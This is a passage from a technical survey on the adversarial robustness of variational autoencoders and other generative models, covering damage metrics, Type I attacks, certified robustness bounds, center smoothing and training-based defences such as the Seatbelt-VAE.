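The ℓ2 distance between two reconstructions needs no labels, but it treats all pixels alike. Adding a white line 20 pixels long to a black background in a 320×320 greyscale image gives an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Brightening every pixel by 0.014, or less than 4 levels out of 255, gives the same distance. Few people would notice the brightening, but the line could be a false detail in a medical scan.

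The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to match human perception better. It compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small regions of two images. MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version, repeats the comparison at several resolutions. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues proposed measuring MS-SSIM twice, once between the original and altered inputs and once between their reconstructions. For a successful attack, the first value is close to 1 and the second is low.

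Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, subtracted the similarity of the reconstructions from the similarity of the inputs to get a "robustness gap". A smaller gap means a more robust model. The single number is convenient, but very different attacks can produce the same gap. A faint attack with an input similarity of 0.95 and a reconstruction similarity of 0.55 has a gap of 0.40, and so does a very visible attack with similarities of 0.60 and 0.20.

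Structural similarity (SSIM) can also stay high when an attack seriously damages one small part of an image. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, attacked networks that turn raw measurements from an MRI scanner into images. Their targeted attack inserted a short white line in the centre of each scan. For one network, E2E-VarNet, the normal and attacked reconstructions of brain scans had an average SSIM of 0.98. The researchers concluded that neither SSIM nor two measures based on pixel error could reliably separate sound reconstructions from those with false details.

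### When the code and the picture disagree

Researchers can also measure how far an attack moves the latent code, for instance with the symmetric KL divergence. Kuzina and colleagues showed in 2021 why this is a poor substitute for looking at the reconstructions. They attacked several β-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST and measured both the shift in the latent code and, using MS-SSIM, the damage to the reconstructions.

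As β increased, targeted attacks moved the code less, which made the encoder look more robust. But the attacked reconstructions still resembled the target's reconstruction more than the original's, and the altered inputs stayed close to the original images. Untargeted attacks followed a similar pattern and still succeeded at large values of β.

A likely explanation is the same shrinking of the codes that affects Khan and Storkey's spectral radius. The average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10. The effect on the latent measure can be large even if the pictures don't change, as an example with a single code dimension shows:

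| Model | Mean for image A | Mean for image B | Standard deviation | Symmetric KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small β | −2 | 2 | 0.1 | 800 |
| Large β | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |

Suppose both decoders turn the two mean codes into the same two pictures. An attack that moves the code from A's to B's does the same damage to either model, but the latent measure is 100 times smaller for the second.

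### Adversarial gain

All these measures of output change depend on the size of the perturbation. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed dividing one by the other:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{D_{\text{in}}\big(x,\, x_{\text{adv}}\big)}$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered input, and $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are distances suited to the inputs and outputs. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers limit how strongly a system can amplify a disturbance. For small perturbations and Euclidean distances, the maximum gain is the largest singular value of the model's Jacobian. In the earlier linear example, this value is 3 for the whole autoencoder.

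A high gain doesn't always mean serious damage. If a perturbation of length 0.001 changes the output by 0.01, the gain is 10. If one of length 0.1 changes it by 0.5, the gain is only 5, although the output changes 50 times as much.

Henderson and colleagues developed the measure mainly for text, where even a small edit can change the correct answer. They warned that a changed output may be the right response to a changed input. In one example from earlier work, an attack on an English–German translator replaced "toddler" with "dog" and "cooking" with "sit". The translator then produced the German words for a sitting dog, as the attacker wanted, but this was also a correct translation of the altered sentence. The same problem arises with images, as when an attack turned the 4 into a 0.

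One partial solution was to compare the gain from an attack with the gain between pairs of ordinary inputs. An unusually high gain is evidence of a mistake, but not proof. For a model that summarises news, the average gain was 2.17 between real texts and 134.62 under attack. One attack replaced seven words of a sentence about handball with "beef". Its gain was only 3.59, because the input had changed so much that a very different summary was reasonable.

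The average of 134.62 probably exaggerates the difference. Henderson and colleagues added 0.0001 to the input distance to avoid dividing by zero. In one of their examples, the input distance was close to zero and the output distance was 0.46, which gave a gain of about 4,694. That figure depends almost entirely on the added constant, and a few such cases can dominate an average.

### Type I attacks

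A low gain can also be a sign of failure. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, searched for inputs that look completely different from the original but produce almost the same output. They call this a Type I attack and the usual kind a Type II attack, after the two types of error in statistics. For a VAE with encoder $e$ and decoder $d$, they minimised

$$\|d(e(x')) - x\| - \lambda\|x' - x\|$$

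where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original image, while the second pushes the input away from it. The search stops when the input has changed by more than one threshold and the output has changed by less than another.

The table gives the average root-mean-square difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Change in input | Change in reconstruction | Ordinary reconstruction error |
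|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| CelebA | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |

On every dataset, the reconstruction changed by less than the model's ordinary error. The gain on MNIST was only about 0.1, even though the altered inputs were meaningless noise. Two face-recognition systems also classified the normal and attacked CelebA reconstructions as the same person.

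Sun and colleagues attribute these attacks to features that a model ignores but should use. Because an encoder compresses its input, very different images can share a code, and whether this is a fault depends on the application. Denoising software should turn a noisy digit into a clean one, but a system for storing images shouldn't turn pure noise into a convincing digit. An untargeted attack in a small norm ball can't detect this weakness, because it searches for small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output.

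### Unequal damage across groups

Even a good measure can mislead when researchers average it over a whole dataset. Ramanaik and colleagues (2024) attacked β-VAEs with β set to 1, 5 and 10, and compared the ℓ2 distance between the normal and attacked reconstructions for young men, old men, young women and old women. The faces came from the training data, where the models should be most reliable.

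At β = 1, damage varied more in the two older groups than in the younger ones, and old women had the highest median. Damage fell in all four groups at β = 5 and rose again at β = 10, but old women remained the least robust group. They were also the smallest group in the dataset, but group size can't fully explain the differences, because men were more robust than women even though there were fewer of them.

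Low reconstruction loss without an attack did not guarantee robustness. Some older faces with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.03 changed by 0.2 or more under attack, while some younger faces with a loss of 0.05 to 0.06 changed by no more than 0.125.

Ramanaik and colleagues also trained classifiers to label the age and gender of the reconstructed faces. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for age, converted to the number of correct labels out of 60 faces in each group.

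| Group | β = 1, normal | β = 1, attacked | β = 5, normal | β = 5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 40 | 27 | 39 | 41 |
| Old men | 58 | 48 | 60 | 58 |
| Young women | 54 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| Old women | 53 | 43 | 54 | 46 |

At β = 5, the attack reduced the number of correct labels from 208 to 198 out of 240, a drop of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 13 points for old women and rose slightly for young men. These differences come from a few faces, so they are weak evidence on their own.

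Which group appears most damaged also depends on whether damage is measured with the classifiers or the ℓ2 distance. At β = 1, the attack reduced the number of correct age labels most for young women (by 17) and the number of correct gender labels most for young men (by 19). Old women had the lowest gender accuracy under attack, at 58%, but the classifier was already least accurate on their unaltered photographs.

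Ramanaik and colleagues noticed that some attacked reconstructions of older people looked like members of larger groups. In a few cases they traced the shift in the latent code. One old woman's code had moved among the codes of young women, and the decoder produced a younger face.

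## What can be guaranteed for every perturbation in the ball?

A failed attack doesn't rule out a damaging perturbation, because a better search may still find one, as GRILL did on NVAE. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ball can change a model's output by more than a stated amount, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented.

An attack gives a lower bound on the largest change a perturbation in the ball can cause, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the strongest known attack changes a reconstruction by 3 and a certificate rules out any change above 10, the worst perturbation changes it by between 3 and 10. Finding the exact value is usually impractical. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that the exact problem is NP-complete for common classifiers, so no known method solves it efficiently for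 every network. Certificates rely on bounds that are easier to compute but can be far above the true maximum.

Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows that an output is stable, not that it is correct.

### r-robustness and the robustness margin

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same. A VAE's reconstruction varies even without an attack, so Camuto and colleagues proposed a weaker condition. A model $f$ is r-robust to a perturbation $\varepsilon$ of an image $x$ if

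$$P\big(\|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\|_2 \le r\big) > P\big(\|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\|_2 > r\big)$$

A model is $r$-robust to a perturbation if its output on the perturbed input is more likely than not to land within distance $r$ of the reference output. For a VAE, the reference is the decoder's reconstruction from the mean code of the original image. The robustness margin is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ within which the model is $r$-robust to every perturbation.

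This condition allows almost half of the reconstructions to be arbitrarily bad. Raising the implied threshold from 50% to, say, 99% gives more reliability but shrinks the margin.

The distance $r$ can't be too small either, or the VAE's own noise will violate the condition even without an attack. For small noise, Camuto and colleagues derive a minimum of $\sqrt{2V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reconstruction summed over its pixels. They describe this value as necessary, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. For a single-pixel reconstruction with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives 0.141, but half of all draws from a Gaussian with that standard deviation fall within 0.067 of the mean.

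### A lower bound on the margin

The noise that makes r-robustness necessary also lets us derive a margin. Let $p$ be the probability that the reconstruction lands within $r$ of the reference when there is no attack. If $p$ is 0.9, an attacker has to lower it by 0.4, to 0.5, to break r-robustness. A small shift in the code can't do this, because the Gaussian distributions of codes before and after the shift overlap heavily.

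How far the attacker must shift the code depends on the decoder. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the codes that decode well from those that decode badly, and it lies at right angles to the direction in which the encoder's standard deviation is smallest. Camuto and colleagues justify this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. If the attacker moves the code a distance $d$ straight towards this boundary, the probability of a good reconstruction falls to

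$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma_{\min}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The probability reaches one half when $d = \sigma_{\min}\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The remaining step converts a distance between codes into a distance between images. A small perturbation $\varepsilon$ moves the mean code by about $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean. The length of $J\varepsilon$ is at most $\|J\|_F\|\varepsilon\|_2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The margin $R$ therefore satisfies, approximately,

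$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

Suppose the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the clean probability is 0.9 and the Jacobian's norm is 2. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, the attacker must move the code by at least 0.128, so the perturbation must have length at least 0.064. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by about 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

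The Frobenius norm makes the bound more conservative than necessary. The encoder can stretch a small perturbation by at most its largest singular value, but the Frobenius norm combines all the singular values. With the 20-dimensional codes that Camuto and colleagues used for MNIST, the norm can be up to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times the largest singular value, so the bound can be smaller than necessary by the same factor.

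### Does more noise help?

Doubling the encoder's noise would double the margin if $p$ stayed fixed, but more noise also lowers $p$. For example, suppose the code has one dimension, the Jacobian's norm is 1, and the reconstruction is within $r$ of the reference whenever the code is within 0.2 of its usual mean.

| Standard deviation | Clean probability $p$ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
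| 0.05 | 0.99994 | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.954 | 0.169 |
| 0.2 | 0.683 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.495 | None |

Here extra noise only makes the bound smaller, and at 0.3 the model isn't r-robust even without an attack. Camuto and colleagues recognise that too much noise ruins the reconstructions. They expect the direct benefit of noise to outweigh this effect when the noise is low, but whether it does depends on the decoder.

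They trained VAEs on MNIST with 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation, and the estimated margins grew with the amount added. Training on noisier codes probably made the decoders more tolerant of shifts in the code, an effect that a formula for a fixed decoder can't capture. Raising β in a β-VAE also increases the encoder's standard deviation. Reducing the Jacobian was harder, because penalising its norm during training made the VAEs worse at generating images.

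### Why this margin is only approximate

The formula uses the encoder's Jacobian at a single image and drops the higher-order terms, which describe how the Jacobian changes nearby. If the Jacobian's norm in the example were 0.01 instead of 2, the formula would give a margin of 12.8. A perturbation that large could erase a typical MNIST digit, and there is no reason to expect an encoder to stay linear that far from the image. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are piecewise linear. The linear approximation is exact for them while the perturbation stays within one piece, but the formula doesn't give the distance to the edge of that piece.

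The derivation also assumes that the perturbation changes only the encoder's mean, not its standard deviation. This is a reasonable simplification because attacks do most of their damage through the mean, but a proof must also cover damage done through the standard deviation. The assumption would hold exactly if the encoder used the same standard deviation for every image.

To test the bound, Camuto and colleagues estimated the margins of five networks on 25 images, for each of three datasets. They ran maximum damage attacks, starting with a large budget and reducing it until most reconstructions under attack stayed within $r$. *The Adversarial Robustness of VAEs*, a plain-language account of this work, describes the bound as valid and relatively tight on all three datasets. The test could have exposed a badly wrong bound, but it can't prove that the bound is right, because the estimated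 margin is too large if the attacks miss the worst perturbation.

### Fixing the Lipschitz constants in advance

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues removed both approximations in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*. Before training, they set Lipschitz constants for the encoder and decoder, which limit how much each network can amplify any change to its input. These limits hold everywhere, unlike a Jacobian, which describes a network only near one image.

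If the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant $b$ and the decoder has Lipschitz constant $a$, a perturbation $\varepsilon$ moves the mean code by at most $b\|\varepsilon\|_2$, and the decoder multiplies this shift by at most $a$. Without noise, the reconstruction changes by at most $ab\|\varepsilon\|_2$, so no perturbation shorter than $r/(ab)$ can change it by more than $r$. For example, if both constants are 5 and $r$ is 8, then $r/(ab)$ is 0.32.

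With noise, the guarantee becomes a probability. Barrett and colleagues compare two random reconstructions, one of the altered image and one of the original. In the simplest version, the encoder uses the same vector of standard deviations $\sigma$ for every image. The average squared distance between the two codes is then at most $b^2\|\varepsilon\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2$. Markov's inequality converts this average into a probability, since a quantity that is never negative can't often be many times larger than its average. The two reconstructions are within $r$ of each other with probability greater than $t$ for every perturbation shorter than

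$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-t)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

There is no certificate if the quantity under the root is negative. (The variances of two independent codes add up to only $2\|\sigma\|_2^2$, so the 4 could be a 2, which would give a slightly larger radius.)

They derive a second radius from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared Gaussian variables. The certificate is the larger of the two radii. The second radius works better when the noise is low or the required probability is high.

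To control the constants, they rebuild each layer of the encoder and decoder in three ways:

1. They make the layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it can rotate or reflect its input but can't stretch it. The method, Björck orthonormalisation, repeatedly replaces each singular value $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.
2. They multiply the result by $M^{1/L}$, where $M$ is the desired Lipschitz constant and $L$ is the number of layers. For three layers and a constant of 5, the multiplier is 1.71.
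3. They replace the usual activation function with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. Sorting can't increase the distance between two inputs, and unlike ReLU it doesn't shrink gradients, which would restrict what such a network can learn.

### How large are the certified radii?

Barrett and colleagues tested this bound on MNIST with ten-dimensional codes, $r = 8$ and a required probability of 50%. The table gives the formulas' values at the lowest and highest noise levels they tried, using the same Lipschitz constant for the encoder and decoder.

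| Lipschitz constant | Radius with $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2 = 0.06$ | Radius with $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2 = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.114 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| 12 | 0.038 | None |

Even the largest radius, 0.239, amounts to a change of only about 2 levels per pixel when spread evenly over the pixels. One of the illustrated attacks had a budget of 3, more than twelve times as large.

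With $r = 8$, the certificate also permits a change in the output almost as large as erasing a typical MNIST digit. Lowering $r$ to 2 cuts the largest radius in the table to about 0.051. Raising the required probability from 50% to 99% has a much smaller effect, reducing the radius at $r = 8$ only from 0.239 to 0.204. The chi-squared bound keeps this reduction small, since Markov's inequality alone would give a radius of 0.021.

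Barrett and colleagues estimated the margins with maximum damage attacks, and every estimate was larger than the certified radius, often much larger. Some of this gap may come from attacks that missed the worst perturbation, but the bound is also loose because it assumes that the encoder and decoder stretch the same direction most. In the earlier linear example, this assumption made the limit twice the true worst case.

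### The cost in reconstruction quality

Smaller Lipschitz constants give larger certified radii but worse reconstructions. In these experiments, the useful range was about 5 to 10. Below 5, reconstruction quality suffered too much, and above 10, the VAEs were about as vulnerable as standard ones.

The constraint also makes the encoder spread its codes well beyond the region that the prior covers, because a decoder that can't stretch small differences needs the codes of different images to be far apart. This makes it harder to generate new images, since a code drawn from the prior may be unlike any that the decoder was trained on. Barrett and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the KL term more weight.

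They worked with small, fully connected networks and trained every model on a 2017 laptop. Lipschitz-constrained classifiers have since become far larger, and Brau and colleagues cite work on models with a billion parameters. Transformers remain difficult because attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so the same perturbation can have a greater effect when the input values are larger. Modified versions of attention have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

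A certificate also depends on the software that computes it. A common method for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier that was certified as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although researchers found more adversarial examples within that radius than that figure allows.

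### Center smoothing

Controlling every layer is impossible for someone who can't retrain the model. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the input, running the model on many noisy copies and combining the results. A smoothed classifier, for example, returns the most common label. If a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies gives some result, a perturbation of length $d$ can't reduce that fraction below

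$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, this bound holds for any model, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have heavily overlapping distributions.

The same formula appears in the derivation of the VAE's margin. A VAE adds noise to the code, so that derivation needs the encoder's Jacobian to convert the result from the code to the image. Smoothing adds noise to the image itself, so it needs no Jacobian or Lipschitz constant.

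When a model outputs images, there is no most common label to return. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead runs the model on the noisy copies, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns its centre. A few outliers can shift an average a long way but barely affect this centre. The method works with many distance measures, including ones based on how similar two images look.

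The proof depends on two overlapping balls. Let $c$ be the centre for the original image, and let $R$ be a radius large enough that the ball around $c$ contains more than half of the outputs for every altered image within the budget. Take any such altered image, with centre $c'$. Its own smallest ball contains at least half of the same outputs and has a radius of at most $R$. Since one ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, they must share a point $y$. By the triangle inequality,

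$$\text{distance}(c, c') \;\le\; \text{distance}(c, y) + \text{distance}(y, c') \;\le\; 2R$$

We can use the smoothing bound to find $R$ without looking at any altered images. If the budget equals $\sigma$, the ball around $c$ must contain just over 84.1% of the outputs for the original image, so that an attack can reduce that share only to about half. If the budget is $2\sigma$, the ball must contain 97.7%.

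Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein use the output with the smallest median distance to all the others. The ball around that output is at most twice as large as the smallest one, which raises the guaranteed limit from $2R$ to $3R$. The final certificate allows for sampling error and holds with 99% confidence. The uncertainty comes only from the random samples used to compute the certificate, and a correct certificate covers every allowed perturbation.

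### What center smoothing can certify

Kumar and Goldstein applied the method to a face detector, which draws a box around each face. For ℓ2 budgets up to 0.5 on CelebA photographs, the certificates guaranteed that the boxes for the original and altered images would overlap by at least 80%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

They also certified autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 budgets between 0.2 and 1. Their main measure for these models was total variation distance, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels and so ignores a uniform change in brightness. In a separate test, they used ℓ2 distance to compare their certificates with an earlier guarantee for models that average the noisy outputs. With a budget of twice the noise level, the earlier guarantee allows the output to change by up to 19.04 on MNIST, where two images can differ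 by at most 28. The center smoothing certificates were lower at every budget tested.

Another experiment used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces an image from 128 latent variables. The certificate covered perturbations of these variables, with ℓ2 budgets of only 0.01 to 0.05. The perceptual distance used satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so the guaranteed limit rose from $3R$ to $10R$.

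All these certificates limit how far the smoothed model's outputs can be from each other, but not how far they can be from the original model's outputs. That second difference stayed well below the certified limits, but it grew as the noise increased. The noise can be much larger than the attack. For example, certifying a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$ involves adding noise with a typical length of about 28. Kumar and Goldstein trained their autoencoders on noisy images to handle this much noise, and the results were worse without such training.

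The method also needs a lot of computation. With the default settings, it runs the model 20,000 times to produce and check one output, and another million times to certify it. The small models in these experiments needed one to three minutes per image, some of them with fewer samples. An image editor that took 5 seconds per run would need about 28 hours for the output and 58 days for the certificate. Using fewer samples weakens the certificate or limits the budget it can cover. Even a million samples are too few to certify a budget of $3\sigma$ with these settings.

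### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Center smoothing limits the change in the output, which is what an untargeted attack tries to maximise. Several recent certificates for systems with generative models cover a different property, often a label. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort a model's answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certify the class. The answer can therefore change greatly without violating the certificate, as long as it stays in the same class.

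*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds noise to an image generator's latent code and certifies the label that a classifier gives to the generated picture. The picture itself can change as long as the label doesn't. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model as part of the defence, to clean up noisy images before a classifier labels them. Its guarantee is also for the classifier's label.

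Other work covers different kinds of perturbation. *Cert-LAS* (2026) aims to guarantee that a watermark identifying the owner of a text-to-image diffusion model survives limited changes to the model's parameters. It does not cover attackers who alter an input image. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives certificates for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) under random perturbations. Such a certificate limits how often the model fails, but an attacker needs only one failure. A model that fails on one perturbation in a million is very reliable under random noise but still open to attack.

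## Does changing the way a model is trained make it robust?

Certificates need specially built layers or a very large number of runs of the model. A less demanding approach is to keep an ordinary architecture, change the training objective, and test the result with attacks. The standard VAE objective has plenty of room for improvement because it never compares an image's code with the codes of its neighbours in the norm ball. Some researchers strengthen the existing terms in the objective, and others add a new term for the neighbours. Both changes make some attacks harder, but several of the reported gains turn out to be smaller when examined closely.

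### Noisier codes

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) starts from a VAE whose encoder adds almost no noise. Such a model can behave like a lookup table, where each training image has its own exact code and neighbouring codes need not decode to similar pictures. Noise discourages this because the decoder has to produce a good picture from any code the encoder might draw.

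The β-VAE encourages noise by giving the KL term a weight β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

A code with one dimension and a fixed linear decoder shows the effect. If the decoder multiplies the code by $w$ and its output has variance $v$, the encoder's best standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\beta + w^2/v}}$$

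With $w^2/v = 99$, the standard deviation of the encoder's noise is 0.1 at β = 1 and about 0.30 at β = 10. The squared error that this noise adds to the reconstruction grows about ninefold, which is why β-VAEs produce blurred pictures.

Willetts and colleagues preferred the β-TCVAE, which does less harm to reconstructions. It leaves the ordinary KL term alone and penalises the total correlation of the code, a measure of how much its dimensions depend on one another:

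$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's distributions over all the training images, and $q(z_j)$ is the same average for one dimension. The total correlation is zero if the dimensions are independent. For two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.83. Training subtracts $(\beta - 1)\,\mathrm{TC}$ from the usual objective. The estimate of this term is biased and needs large batches. With small batches, the method behaves much like a β-VAE.

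Only experiments can show whether this penalty helps, because making the code's dimensions independent across a dataset doesn't limit how far a small perturbation can move any single code. The case for the penalty is partly intuitive. If one dimension controlled skin tone in a set of faces, an attacker would have to move that dimension a long way to change the skin tone.

Willetts and colleagues attacked models trained on dSprites (simple shapes), Chairs and 3D Faces. For each model, they took 10 pairs of original and target images and ran a targeted latent-space attack on each pair with 50 penalty weights on the perturbation's size, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. They measured robustness by the attacker's final loss, which is the penalty plus the remaining KL divergence from the target's code. The loss rose with β on all three datasets. Changing the code's size from 4 to 128 dimensions made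 little difference.

This score has two weaknesses. At the largest penalties, the attacker may barely change the image, so the loss mostly reflects how far apart the two codes were to begin with. The score can also fall when a model becomes useless. In many cases, the encoder began to ignore its input at very high β and give every image nearly the same code. The loss then dropped again because the attacker could reach the target's code without changing the image.

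An example on CelebA shows why a defence that works against targeted attacks may not work against untargeted ones. The attack altered a photograph of Hugh Jackman to make the reconstruction look like Anna Wintour, and it worked on a standard VAE. It failed on the β-TCVAE, whose reconstruction did not look like Wintour. But that reconstruction was also a poor picture of Jackman, which might be enough for an untargeted attacker.

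Researchers disagree about whether the noise in a VAE makes it more robust. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues note that others have attributed the vulnerability of VAEs to limitations of their probabilistic formulation, and propose an adversarially robust autoencoder with a deterministic code instead. However, Tabacof and colleagues had earlier found VAEs slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders.

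### The Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues wanted the robustness of the β-TCVAE without its blurred reconstructions, so they turned to hierarchical VAEs, which reconstruct images more accurately. They first added the total correlation penalty to a simple hierarchy, in which each layer of latent variables depends on the one above and the decoder receives only the bottom layer. This did not produce the robustness they had seen in single-layer VAEs. They suggest this is because an attacker needs to manipulate only the bottom layer.

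The Seatbelt-VAE gives the decoder every layer at once:

$$p(x, z^1, \dots, z^L) = p(x \mid z^1, \dots, z^L)\; p(z^L) \prod_{i=1}^{L-1} p(z^i \mid z^{i+1})$$

The penalty applies only to the top layer, $z^L$, because training had trouble converging when it applied to the bottom layer or to all layers. With a single layer, the model reduces to the β-TCVAE.

Willetts and colleagues adapted the attack to this model by summing the KL divergences of all layers, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer. At the largest values of β on Chairs and 3D Faces, the attacker's final loss grew by a factor of about 10 million, while the β-TCVAE showed no comparable rise.

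We can infer little about the pictures from that factor, because a KL divergence also grows when the standard deviations shrink. Even if the means don't change, shrinking the standard deviations by a factor of about 3,200 is enough to multiply the divergence by 10 million. A second measure, the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the target image after the attack, only doubled. This is still evidence of protection, and Willetts and colleagues used a pixel distance to check that the attacks weren't failing merely because the models' reconstructions had become worse. Attacks on the output were generally less effective than attacks on the code, and the penalised models also resisted output attacks better than standard VAEs did.

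The Seatbelt-VAE largely met the goal for reconstruction quality. As β rose, its training objective (computed without the extra penalty) got worse much more slowly than the β-TCVAE's. With four layers and β = 20, it preserved the identity of CelebA faces whose finer features the β-TCVAE had lost. In the Jackman example, the attacked reconstruction still looked like him. However, all these attacks were targeted, and they penalised the perturbation's size instead of confining it to a norm ball, so the experiments don't measure the largest damage possible within a fixed budget.

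### Attacks on β-VAEs and NVAE

In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on β-VAEs, and the attacks still succeeded at β = 10. The perturbations had a length of at most 1, or about 9 levels per pixel if spread evenly over a Fashion-MNIST image.

The higher β also had a price. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the test images, which is lower for a better model.

| β | Negative log-likelihood |
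|---|---|
| 0.5 | 234.9 |
| 1 | 233.9 |
| 2 | 235.5 |
| 4 | 239.0 |
| 10 | 250.6 |

The difference of 16.7 means that the model with β = 10 typically gives a test image a probability about 18 million times lower than the model with β = 1 does.

Khan and Storkey, and to a lesser extent Ramanaik and colleagues, found some benefit from a higher β. These results are compatible with the successful attacks, because a higher β can increase the perturbation needed for a given amount of damage while leaving it within the attacker's reach. The benefit is also hard to separate from blurring, since an attack can do less damage to the output of a model that already produces similar blurred pictures for every input.

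Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE to test whether depth protects a model. They used 15 CelebA faces and three targets, which gave 45 altered images. The table gives the average similarity (MS-SSIM) for attacks on different numbers of latent variable groups, starting with the coarsest.

| Groups attacked | Original and altered inputs | Normal and attacked reconstructions | Target's and attacked reconstructions |
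|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The altered inputs looked almost the same as the originals, but their reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and head position. With one, two or four groups, the reconstructions resembled the target's more than the original's. With eight, they were slightly closer to the original's, so the attack had partly failed as a targeted attack, although a similarity of 0.46 still indicates serious damage.

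These attacks show that a deep hierarchy is not enough to make a model robust, even with NVAE's penalty on the largest singular value of each layer. They do not refute the claim that the Seatbelt-VAE is robust, because NVAE has no total correlation penalty.

Kuzina and colleagues computed a score that other researchers had proposed for detecting unusual images. It is a version of the training objective in which the prior replaces the encoder's distribution for some groups of latent variables. The altered faces scored as more unusual than real ones however many groups were replaced. A system could use this score to reject suspicious inputs, but the attacks weren't designed to keep it low, and an adaptive attacker could add it to the attack's objective.

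### Training an encoder to be smooth

More noise and more independence affect an encoder's sensitivity only indirectly. In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) traced this sensitivity to the VAE objective, which constrains the encoder only at the training images. They built a tiny VAE with a finite list of possible images and used a table of probabilities as its encoder. If an image wasn't in the training data, its row of the table didn't affect the objective, so training left the row unchanged. The decoder became smooth, but the encoder was erratic between the training images. A neural network doesn't treat each image separately, but its objective also constrains the encoder only at the training images.

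Their remedy is to search for a bad neighbour of each training image $x_a$ and train the encoder on both. The search is an untargeted latent-space attack that uses the Wasserstein distance $W$:

$$x_b = x_a + \underset{\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; W\big(q(z|x_a),\, q(z|x_a+d)\big)$$

For Gaussian codes with independent dimensions, the squared distance is

$$W^2 = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_a - \sigma_b\|_2^2$$

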